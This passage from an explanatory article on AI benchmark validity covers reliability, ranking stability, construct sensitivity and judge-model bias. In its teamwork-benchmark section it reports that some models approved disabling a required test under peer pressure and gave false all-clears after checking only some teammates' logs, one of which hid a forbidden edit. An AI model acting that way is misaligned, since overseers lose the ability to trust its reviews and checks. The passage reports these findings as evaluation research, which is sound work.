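because the standard deviation of *T*, divided by that of the score, is the square root of the reliability. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity, in the sense of correlation with the capability, cannot exceed the square root of reliability. With a reliability of 0.90 the limit is 0.95. Rewording experiments estimate the reliability but provide no information about corr(*T*, *C*), so a stability of 0.90 is compatible with any validity from 0 to 0.95. Validity could even be negative, if weaker models had much more of the nuisance trait.

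This formula allows the capability and the nuisance trait to be correlated, and they may well be, since more capable models may also follow formatting instructions better. If the two correlate 0.5 in the example above, and their variances stay the same, the correlation between prompts rises only from 0.90 to 0.93, while the correlation with capability rises from 0.45 to 0.74. The benchmark would then be fairly useful for ranking those models. But the correlation between the two traits could weaken later, because a developer could improve a model's formatting, and so its score, without improving its reasoning.

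The ceiling applies to ordinary correlations between scores, but it is only a guide for rank correlations, especially when an experiment includes few models.

### When stability counts as evidence

The same formula shows why unstable rankings count against a benchmark. With conventional scoring, the rankings of four open-weight models on GPQA Diamond had an average correlation of only 0.15 across Hua and colleagues' templates. If that figure is taken as the reliability, scores from a single template could not correlate more than √0.15, or 0.39, with any lasting trait of the models, including knowledge of science. When a judge model scored the answers instead, the average correlation rose to 0.50 and the maximum to 0.71. Four models are too few for precise estimates, but the instability helped reveal a defect in the scoring.

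Whether stability counts in a benchmark's favour depends on how often an invalid benchmark would be stable too. The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability of a stable ranking if the benchmark is valid, divided by the probability of a stable ranking if it is not. In the invented cases below, a valid benchmark is stable 90 percent of the time, and before the test it is equally likely to be valid or invalid. (Validity is really a matter of degree, so this is a simplification.)

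| Main reason to doubt the benchmark | Chance that an invalid benchmark is stable | Likelihood ratio | Chance of validity after a stable result | Chance of validity after an unstable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores depend on accidents of formatting | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Scores reflect a lasting nuisance trait | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |

If the suspected fault is sensitivity to formatting, stable rankings under rephrased prompts are useful evidence that a benchmark is valid, because most benchmarks with that fault would have produced unstable rankings. Stable rankings barely change the odds that the benchmark is valid when the suspected fault is that it measures a nuisance trait. In both cases, unstable rankings change those odds more than stable ones do, because valid benchmarks rarely produce unstable rankings.

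Real benchmarks can have both formatting problems and problems that rewording does not reveal. When a benchmark is new and its scoring rule is untested, formatting may affect the scores, so it is worth trying several templates. Once the scoring works, the remaining doubts tend to be about memorised questions, answer style or a narrow choice of tasks, and rewording the prompts would not reveal most of those faults. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, rankings on all six benchmarks remained stable under rewording, with coefficients above 0.9. All six may be valid for their purposes, but a check that every benchmark passes does little to identify the valid ones.

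### Moritz Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives a broader defence of rankings. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. Hardt has published a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), and set out his case in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual criticisms, including that models exploit quirks of the data and that test scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. But he thinks benchmarks clearly drove progress in machine learning, and he wants to know why they worked.

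Hardt argues that model rankings replicate even though scores do not. Researchers found that popular image classifiers rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s. ImageNet rankings also carry over well to many other datasets. For a harder test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset drawn from noisy web data and designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order. But accuracy does not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than measurements of individual models.

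This is much better evidence than a stable order under rewording, because the researchers replaced all the data. It supports generalisation across datasets, which a researcher needs to choose between designs. The researcher can make that choice without saying what trait the winning design has more of. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar exception for an employer who uses a test only to predict some other outcome. But a benchmark author who reports that one model reasons better than another is making a claim about a trait.

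Hardt himself argues that the case is weaker for language models. Researchers cannot control what the models trained on, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test. He compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. Such preparation is a nuisance trait, and its effect could persist across any number of paraphrases. To address it directly, he proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test.

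Language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this type can change the order of the leaders. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak models are then added. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, where A drops from second place to fourth. A's average becomes 2, B's stays at 1.67, and B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Hardt says that a more diverse set of tasks necessarily makes a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. He also warns of bias in judge models, so his results on image classifiers do not simply transfer to language models.

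### Uses that depend on distances

Many uses of benchmark scores depend on the scores themselves as well as the ranking. For example, the rankings of the invented models A to E on the original and reworded prompts had a Spearman coefficient of 0.9. But if a company required a score of 85 before release, three of the models would pass on the original prompts and only one on the reworded ones.

Price statistics depend on how far apart models are in capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI services has fallen at a given level of capability. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale for 782 models, then regressed the logarithm of posted prices on capability and month. The differences between months give the change in price at constant capability.

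Ten benchmarks, called anchors, link older and newer models on the scale. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models released in different years, and flagged six. The pattern is consistent with contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six, and the rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998 over 496 models.

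The price index was less stable. Zhu handled error in the capability estimates in three ways. The method fixed in advance draws several plausible values for each model. Regression calibration pulls imprecise estimates towards the average for models that entered the market at the same time. The simplest method uses the estimates without correction. The table gives the annual fall in the logarithm of the price per token from January 2025 to July 2026.

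| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (fixed in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

If the estimates are taken at face value, dropping the six benchmarks reduces the annual fall in price from about 59 percent to about 32 percent. Under the method fixed in advance, the difference is smaller and could be zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is right, but notes that drawing plausible values without using the price data weakens the estimated link between price and capability.

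The index changed because the spacing between the models changed. Three models scoring 60, 70 and 80 are in the same order as three scoring 60, 61 and 80, but the step from the lowest to the middle model is half the range in the first case and a twentieth in the second. Taking the estimates in Zhu's data at face value, one standard deviation of capability was associated with a difference of 1.00 in log price before the exclusion and 0.48 after it. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about the same amount either way, so that improvement counted for roughly half as much in the index after the exclusion.

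The correlation of 0.998 between the index with and without the six suspect benchmarks is unsurprising, because both versions share most of their benchmark scores and the models varied widely in capability. Zhu's own analysis identified the six as suspect, so removing them shows how much the index depends on them but cannot confirm that they are contaminated. That analysis was organised around Kane's four inferences and recorded a failure at the scoring stage. The ranking was therefore almost perfectly stable despite serious doubts about whether the scores reflected capability at all.

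### The validity checks of a teamwork benchmark

Some papers now include a whole appendix on validity. One is *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 240 tasks on eight aspects of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut or noticing that nobody is responsible for a job. The model under test joins a small simulated team. One teammate follows a branching script and creates a problem, while other language models play most of the remaining teammates. Two judge models label the tested model's messages, a third settles disagreements, and the labels determine the scripted teammate's next line. A program checks the final outcome. The researchers tested 19 models in 25 configurations.

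The appendix describes five checks. None of them rewords the prompts, but most are tests of stability in some other respect.

| Check | Main result | Inference it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished tasks and repeat runs | Kendall's coefficient of 0.87 between published and unpublished tasks; correlations of at least 0.98 between runs | Generalisation to similar tasks and new runs |
| People's labels compared with the judges' | Agreement on 33 of 40 messages | Scoring, for the labels only |
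| Estimated scores if every model had taken the same tasks | Kendall's coefficient of 0.97 with the published ranking | Scoring, for the rule on which tasks count |
| Search for weak tasks | The median task correlates 0.68 with the score for its aspect of teamwork | Generalisation across tasks |
| Tasks from real records compared with tasks from older benchmarks | Kendall's coefficient of 0.92 between the two rankings | Generalisation across sources |

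The evidence for generalisation is strong. The averages are also steadier than the individual results, since only 79 percent of tests gave the same verdict in all three runs. The human check is more limited. Two people labelled 20 messages each, with only one label per message, so the check cannot show how often people agree. The labels are also used only to steer the conversation, so the check does not cover the final verdicts. For two of the eight aspects, Wu and colleagues read all 315 failed runs and corrected 19 where a grading error had decided the verdict. This is useful evidence for the scoring, but reading failures cannot reveal undeserved passes.

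About two fifths of the tasks come from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and models rank on them much as they do on the rest. The origin of a task therefore makes little difference to the ranking within the benchmark, although scores were 10.7 points lower on average for tasks built from existing benchmarks. The similar rankings are not evidence about real teamwork, because the researchers turned the real records into the same kind of simulation as the other tasks, with the same kind of scripted teammate.

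A separate analysis of the negotiation tasks shows that an overall ranking can be stable even when the scoring of one component is disputed. In these tasks, a teammate presses for a worse deal and threatens to leave. A model gets 1 for meeting every criterion, including the best joint deal, 0.5 for holding firm without doing so, and 0 for giving in. Wu and colleagues also scored each run by the agreement's total value to both sides, giving 0 to runs that ended without a valid agreement. The two negotiation rankings were negatively correlated, with a Spearman coefficient of −0.41. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, ranked first of 18 under the original rule and last under the alternative, because it often held firm but reached fewer agreements. Yet using the alternative score in the overall average hardly changed the overall ranking, with a coefficient of at least 0.98. Negotiation is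 one of eight components, so the overall ranking can be stable whether or not the original rule measures good teamwork.

To keep a lack of subject knowledge from looking like poor teamwork, the benchmark scores each model only on tasks that it can solve alone when it has all the facts. Even so, the overall score correlates 0.92 with a public index of general capability across 17 models. More capable models may be better teammates, or the filter may leave some differences in task ability in the scores. Gemini 4 Argon scores 11 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 although the two are within a point of each other on the index, so the benchmark does not simply duplicate the index. The stability checks cannot show whether those 11 points reflect teamwork or some other lasting difference between the models.

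The paper's experiments with larger teams give partly unfavourable evidence on extrapolation. The five leading models passed at least 93 percent of the benchmark's tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. In a software task outside the scored set, Claude Opus 5.5 approved disabling a required test in 22 percent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more supported the request. In another task, models had to review their teammates' test logs, one of which someone had altered to hide a forbidden edit. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave false all-clears after checking only some of the logs in 74 percent of their combined runs with sixteen teammates, and in none with one or four. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol checked all sixteen logs every time. Wu and colleagues leave tests with human teammates to future work.

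## Whether scores change when the capability changes

Rewording experiments test whether a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A scoring program that marks every answer correct would pass every such test, even though it would give full marks to a model that cannot add. Researchers can detect this kind of failure only by changing something relevant and checking whether the score changes too. Construct sensitivity is how often the score changes in these cases.

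A milder version of the problem occurs in real benchmarks. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests models on satisfiability, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Models can reach deceptively high accuracy by answering "satisfiable" too often, so the benchmark requires any model that answers "satisfiable" to supply an assignment, which a program checks.

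### Invariance tests and contrast sets

The idea of testing both halves together comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it into CheckList, a method for testing specific behaviours of language-processing models. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the two relevant kinds of test. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the model's prediction, while a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a particular way. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

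In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed testing models on contrast sets. A contrast set is a sample of close variants of one test item, each with its own correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every variant right. For example, one could build a contrast set from the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips (48 sold in April, half as many in May).

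| Version | Correct answer | A model that works it out | A model that has memorised "72" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Maria instead of Natalia | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Twice as many in May | 144 | 144 | 72 |

Only the last row separates the two models. Counting whole sets is also stricter than averaging over items. A model that solves 80 percent of the originals and 80 percent of the edited versions could have solved both versions for anywhere from 60 to 80 percent of the problems.

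The expected change depends on what researchers are testing. If they edit a correct answer to make it wrong, a judge model's verdict should change. If they edit a problem to change its answer without making it harder, a capable model should give the new answer and get the same score.

### How often judge models notice a change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied both tests to judge models, and separately audited the label sets that researchers use to validate judges. They describe a judge by two probabilities:

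- *S*, its invariance, is the probability that its verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
- *R*, its construct sensitivity, is the probability that its verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

Whether an edit should change the judge's verdict depends on the criterion. Making a sentence more formal matters if the judge is assessing tone, but not if it is assessing accuracy. The size of the edit is irrelevant, since replacing "some" with "all" can change a verdict that rewriting a whole paragraph would not affect.

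Chen and colleagues prove that neither probability constrains the other. They imagine a judge that, for any *s* and *r* between 0 and 1, keeps its verdict with probability *s* after a harmless edit and changes it with probability *r* after an edit of the other kind. Because the two rules apply to different edits, *s* and *r* can be chosen independently. The proof shows only what is logically possible, since this judge has to distinguish the two kinds of edit. In practice, a judge that changes its verdict more readily will usually have a higher *R* and a lower *S*.

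A judge that never changes its verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and one that always changes it has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. The average of *S* and *R* is 0.5 for both judges, so the team reports the two numbers separately and never interprets *R* without *S*. A useful baseline is a judge that changes its verdict at random, equally often after either kind of edit, which gives *R* = 1 − *S*.

The experiment used one construct, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Four types of edit widened a claim, for example by extending it from one basin to all basins. Three types strengthened it without widening it, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Control edits changed only the surface of the sentence.

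Language models wrote and screened the edits, but three people decided whether each one changed the correct verdict. They labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original, and their pairwise agreement averaged 85 percent. By majority, they confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that the team had intended to change the meaning. An earlier version of the procedure used a model for this decision. In one check, that model rejected all 12 strengthening edits, and each time it classified the sentence as changed but the change as unimportant. A test set filtered this way would have contained only edits that a model could already recognize as important.

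The seven judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The team chose the cut-off for turning the judges' grades into verdicts so that every judge had an *S* of at least 0.90. The average *S* was then 0.945 and the average *R* was 0.319. A random judge with the same *S* would have an *R* of 0.055, so the judges did respond to the content of the claims, but they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered.

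Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7 Flash tied for the highest invariance, 0.979, and had the two lowest sensitivities, 0.093 and 0.168. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, with an invariance of 0.917. The cut-offs account for some of this pattern, because a stricter cut-off raises *S* and lowers *R*. Even so, anyone choosing the most invariant of these seven judges would have chosen one of the two least sensitive.

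| Edit | Kind | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another domain | Widens | 0.445 |
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Widens | 0.445 |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strengthens | 0.379 |
| Turn one observation into a general property | Widens | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Widens | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | Strengthens | 0.235 |
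| Remove a hedge | Strengthens | 0.210 |
| Reorder clauses | Surface only | 0.084 |
| Use a more formal register | Surface only | 0.053 |
| Change the formatting | Surface only | 0.029 |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 38 percent of widening edits and 26 percent of strengthening edits. All seven judges changed their verdict more often after widening edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The two groups overlap, since judges noticed the removal of conditions, a strengthening edit, more often than two of the four kinds of widening. Another way of grouping the edits fits the results about as well. The differences between individual edits are clearer than the difference between the two groups. If a developer trained a model to keep its hedges, a benchmark scored by judges like these would show little of the improvement.

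The results may not hold for other constructs, such as helpfulness or correct reasoning. The paper refers to four domains but does not list them, and the judges did not include the most capable current models. *R* also counts every change of verdict, including changes in the wrong direction.

The average *S* is probably too favourable, because the team had to drop the two of its five control types that lengthened sentences, one by padding them and the other by renaming something already mentioned. Annotators agreed on these only 69 and 40 percent of the time, below the required 75. One annotator in three thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims about it. Without these two types, the controls leave out length, one of the best-known sources of bias in judges.

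Two claims in the paper are untested. The first, from the abstract, is that asking a model to be accurate affects widening and strengthening in opposite directions, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet run. The second is Chen and colleagues' prediction that combining several judges would raise *S* and leave *R* unchanged.

### Problems with altered numbers or logic

In the best-known test of this kind on a whole benchmark, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They made other versions harder with one or two extra clauses, and added an irrelevant remark to others. In one problem with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct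 total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
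| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

A lower score means something different in each column. Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it, so a lower score suggests that a model had learned something specific to the original problems. Extra clauses make a problem harder, and a valid benchmark of reasoning should give lower scores on harder problems. Irrelevant remarks don't change the answer, but school problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so some of the errors may come from treating every number as part of the solution.

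Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. The evidence from the new numbers is weaker than it first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that lets each problem have its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was significant for only eight models. The new problems also contained larger numbers on average, which makes the arithmetic harder. After the researchers adjusted for this, the change remained significant for four of the eight.

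The other models may still have been affected, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under a different set of statistical assumptions. But the reanalysis shows how an edit meant to preserve difficulty can raise it slightly and produce an effect that looks like memorisation.

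*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separated two kinds of edit more carefully. It edited each of 279 of the hardest problems from MATH in two ways, one that kept the original method of solution and one that made it fail. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The harder version gives the presenters an order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed this version in 10 of 20 attempts, in some cases because it solved the original problem instead.

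All 18 models scored lower when an edit to the problem made the original solution method stop working. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3 percent on the original problems, 95.0 percent after milder edits and 78.5 percent after these harder ones. The harder edits also require more advanced mathematics, so the drop reflects both the added difficulty and the models' habit of using the original method where it no longer works. The team read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40 percent of them to memorisation.

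The milder edits, which kept the solution method, were more revealing for a small model, MetaMath-13B. Before the edits, it solved 32.3 percent of the problems from the public training portion of MATH and 5.2 percent of those from the test portion. Afterward, it solved 7.3 and 7.8 percent. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared, which suggests that most of that advantage came from having learned those particular problems.

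If an edit makes a problem easier, added difficulty can't explain a drop in scores. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is simply that Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9 percent of the original riddles right and 50.7 percent of the altered versions. A group of 100 people got 50.5 percent of the originals and 80.5 percent of the altered versions right.

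People found the altered versions easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' errors. The team also gave each model the first 40 percent of every riddle and asked it to continue. When a model could reproduce a riddle almost word for word, it was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. This is fairly direct evidence that memorised answers raised the scores on the originals.

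The comparison with humans is uneven because the researchers excluded trials in which a person already knew the riddle but didn't do the same for the models. The altered questions are also still about how the event is possible, which encourages a search for a trick. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the result is little evidence of how well they would do with it. The weakness was also more serious in some models than in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and was right 91 percent of the time overall.

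Models with extended reasoning still had this problem in 2025. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that models such as OpenAI's o3 fell back on the familiar solution when researchers subtly changed well-known mathematical problems and puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same kind of error on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Both papers use famous problems because these are the most likely to trigger recall, so their error rates are poor estimates of how often models make this mistake on ordinary tasks.

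### Defining a concept and using it

A question can also be insensitive because models with and without the capability both answer it correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this affects many exams originally written for people. Such an exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly.

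The team calls a set of questions a keystone if it rules out every human misunderstanding. In their notation, an interpretation *f* labels each possible use of a concept as valid or invalid, *f*\* is the correct interpretation, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions *K* is a keystone if it is a minimal set with this property:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *K*, then *f* = *f*\*

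The inference depends on the model's interpretation of the concept, *f*, being one that a person could have (a member of *F*ₕ). If it isn't, the model might answer every keystone question correctly and still misuse the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly in three kinds of task. They failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. When deciding whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27 percent of the time. The published rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error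 rate so that guessing would score 1.

These models defined nearly all the concepts correctly, so definition questions could barely distinguish between them. Their ability to use the concepts varied much more. When asked for an example of a concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct one 23 percent of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62 percent of the time.

Whether the pattern is specific to language models is less clear. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The post also halves all three error rates, although the team doubled only one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar concern with examples of mistakes that, in their view, a person who understood the concept would not make. Such examples are weaker evidence than a measured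 comparison with people. Someone can understand what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write a bad one, so failures to produce examples may partly reflect limited skill at writing under constraints.

The study also measured how often a model was inconsistent about whether its own example fitted the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, so this incoherence was far from universal even among the models of early 2025. However, a low score would not establish understanding, because a model with a consistent misconception would also score low.

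### Models with a known difference

Altering the questions tests a benchmark indirectly, by catching models that reach the right answer in the wrong way. A more direct test keeps the questions the same and changes the model. Researchers take one model, train a copy of it in the capability, and check whether the copy scores higher. They can also train another copy in something irrelevant that might affect the score. This comes closest to what the causal account of validity requires. In an invented example, the benchmark claims to measure algebra:

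| Version of the model | Score if the benchmark measures algebra | Score if it mostly rewards answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 |
| Trained in algebra, with the usual answer format | 65 | 51 |
| Trained only in the answer format | 51 | 65 |

The second copy is necessary because practice problems teach a model how to lay out an answer as well as how to find it. If researchers had trained only the algebra copy, on problems in the benchmark's own format, its score might have risen on either kind of benchmark.

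In a small experiment in the appendix of *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, using templates that did not appear in the test. Its accuracy rose slightly on new problems with one extra clause and fell on problems with two. If the training had improved multi-step reasoning in general, both scores should have risen. The model most likely learned something specific to the easier problems, in which case its higher score on them was not evidence of better reasoning.

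The team inferred that more training data would not improve the reasoning of language models. That conclusion is too broad to draw from an experiment with one small model and one kind of training data, and o1-preview already scored 94 percent on the problems with two extra clauses. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the benchmark, since a developer who reported only the results on the easier set would have announced an improvement.

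Researchers can also run the comparison in reverse, by removing a capability from a copy of the model and checking whether the copy scores lower. Removal can damage other abilities, such as following instructions, and the score might fall for that reason. The copy might also retain the capability but stop showing it when asked directly. A benchmark that still detected the capability would then look insensitive to its removal. In both directions, researchers need evidence from outside the benchmark that the capability has changed, because relying on the benchmark score alone would make the comparison circular.

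## Biases that judge models share

Many benchmarks set open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, that have no answer key. A judge model usually scores the answers. Benchmark developers may repeat the scoring with a second judge and report that the two agree, to show that the results don't depend on the choice of judge. But two judges can agree because they both recognise good answers or make the same mistakes.

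### How judges score answers

A judge model receives instructions, a question and one or more answers. In single-answer scoring, it grades one answer, for example from 1 to 5. In pairwise choice, it picks the better of two answers, and the benchmark turns many such choices into a ranking. In rubric scoring, it grades an answer on several criteria, such as clarity and correctness. Any of these formats can include a reference answer, so that the judge mainly has to compare texts rather than rely on its own knowledge.

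The format of a judging task can bias the result. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports tests run for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. When eight models chose between two answers, they picked the second about 61 percent of the time. Small changes to the wording or labels could change this figure by 5 to 10 percentage points. With one labelling scheme, telling the judges to avoid position bias increased the bias by more than 5 points. In rubric scoring, the average grade for clarity was about 3.5 percent lower when clarity was the last criterion. Changing the scale also changed the scores, and one text averaged 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5 but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale of letters.

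Judges can also respond to features of an answer other than its quality, such as length or formatting. Length is a source of bias only if it raises a judge's score by more than the answer's quality justifies. It is hard to tell how much of a preference for long answers is bias, because long answers may be more complete. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) note in *JudgeSense* that people preferred the longer answer in about 70 percent of the usable comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes.

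Judges can also be biased by who wrote an answer. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models recognise their own writing and favour it, a bias called self-preference. In preference leakage, a judge favours a model that was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. Even models from unrelated developers may have learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages. Leaving the judge's own answers out of a ranking prevents self-preference but not the other two problems.

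### What agreement between judges can hide

A bias that judges share works like a nuisance trait that persists across reworded prompts. Suppose that quality accounts for 40% of the variance in a judge's scores, the shared bias for another 40%, and noise specific to that judge for the remaining 20%.

Suppose 40% of the variance in each judge's scores comes from quality, 40% from a bias that all the judges share, and 20% from noise private to each judge. If these three parts are uncorrelated, two judges' scores correlate at 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and one judge's score correlates with quality at √0.4, or 0.63. Averaging five judges reduces only the private noise, so the correlation with quality rises only to √(0.4/0.84), or 0.69. No number of judges could raise it above √(0.4/0.8), or 0.71.

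The result would be very different if each judge had a bias of its own, unrelated to the others:

| | All judges share one bias | Each judge has its own bias |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of one judge with quality | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Correlation of five averaged judges with quality | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Limit with unlimited judges | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A benchmark author who chose judges for their agreement would choose the panel with the shared bias, although the other panel's average score is much more accurate. Two unbiased judges would also correlate at 0.8 with each other if quality accounted for 80% of the variance in their scores, but each would then correlate at 0.89 with quality instead of 0.63.

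A shared bias affects a ranking of models only if it helps some models more than others. The order stays the same if every judge scores every answer half a point too high, but if they all overrate long answers, models that write longer answers move up, and replacing one judge with another doesn't correct this.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Percentages of agreement can mislead for a simpler reason, which is that judges sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

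κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects, so they agree on 90 percent. But each judge accepts 90 percent of the answers, and two judges who accepted answers at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

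Kappa corrects only for the agreement that would arise if the judges' verdicts were unrelated. If both judges accept the same bad answers because they share a bias toward the style of those answers, kappa counts this as agreement beyond chance.

*Reliability without Validity*, by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), is the largest study of judge models so far, and kappa is central to it. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench mostly tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, JudgeBench whether it can identify the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench whether it prefers the better of two responses.

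On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's choices 79 to 85 percent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The team attributes each judge's gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, but chance cannot account for all of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since a comparison can end in a win for either answer or a tie. At that level, a match rate of 85 percent would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the roughly 0.48 they associate with it.

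The gap probably arises because the match rate leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A judge that seldom declares a tie would then disagree with people on nearly all of those comparisons. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a match rate of about 65 percent over all comparisons. On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance agreement explains almost the whole gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels 95.6 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.91 if chance agreement is one half, close to the reported 0.90.

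The judges' ranking also depended heavily on the benchmark. According to the published kappas, Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. That is a change of 15 places, which matches the paper's main text, though its abstract gives 14. The ranking was unstable partly because the judges were so close on MT-Bench, where neighbours differed by about 0.006 on average. But GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, which differed by only 0.04 on MT-Bench, had kappas of 0.31 and 0.88 on JudgeBench.

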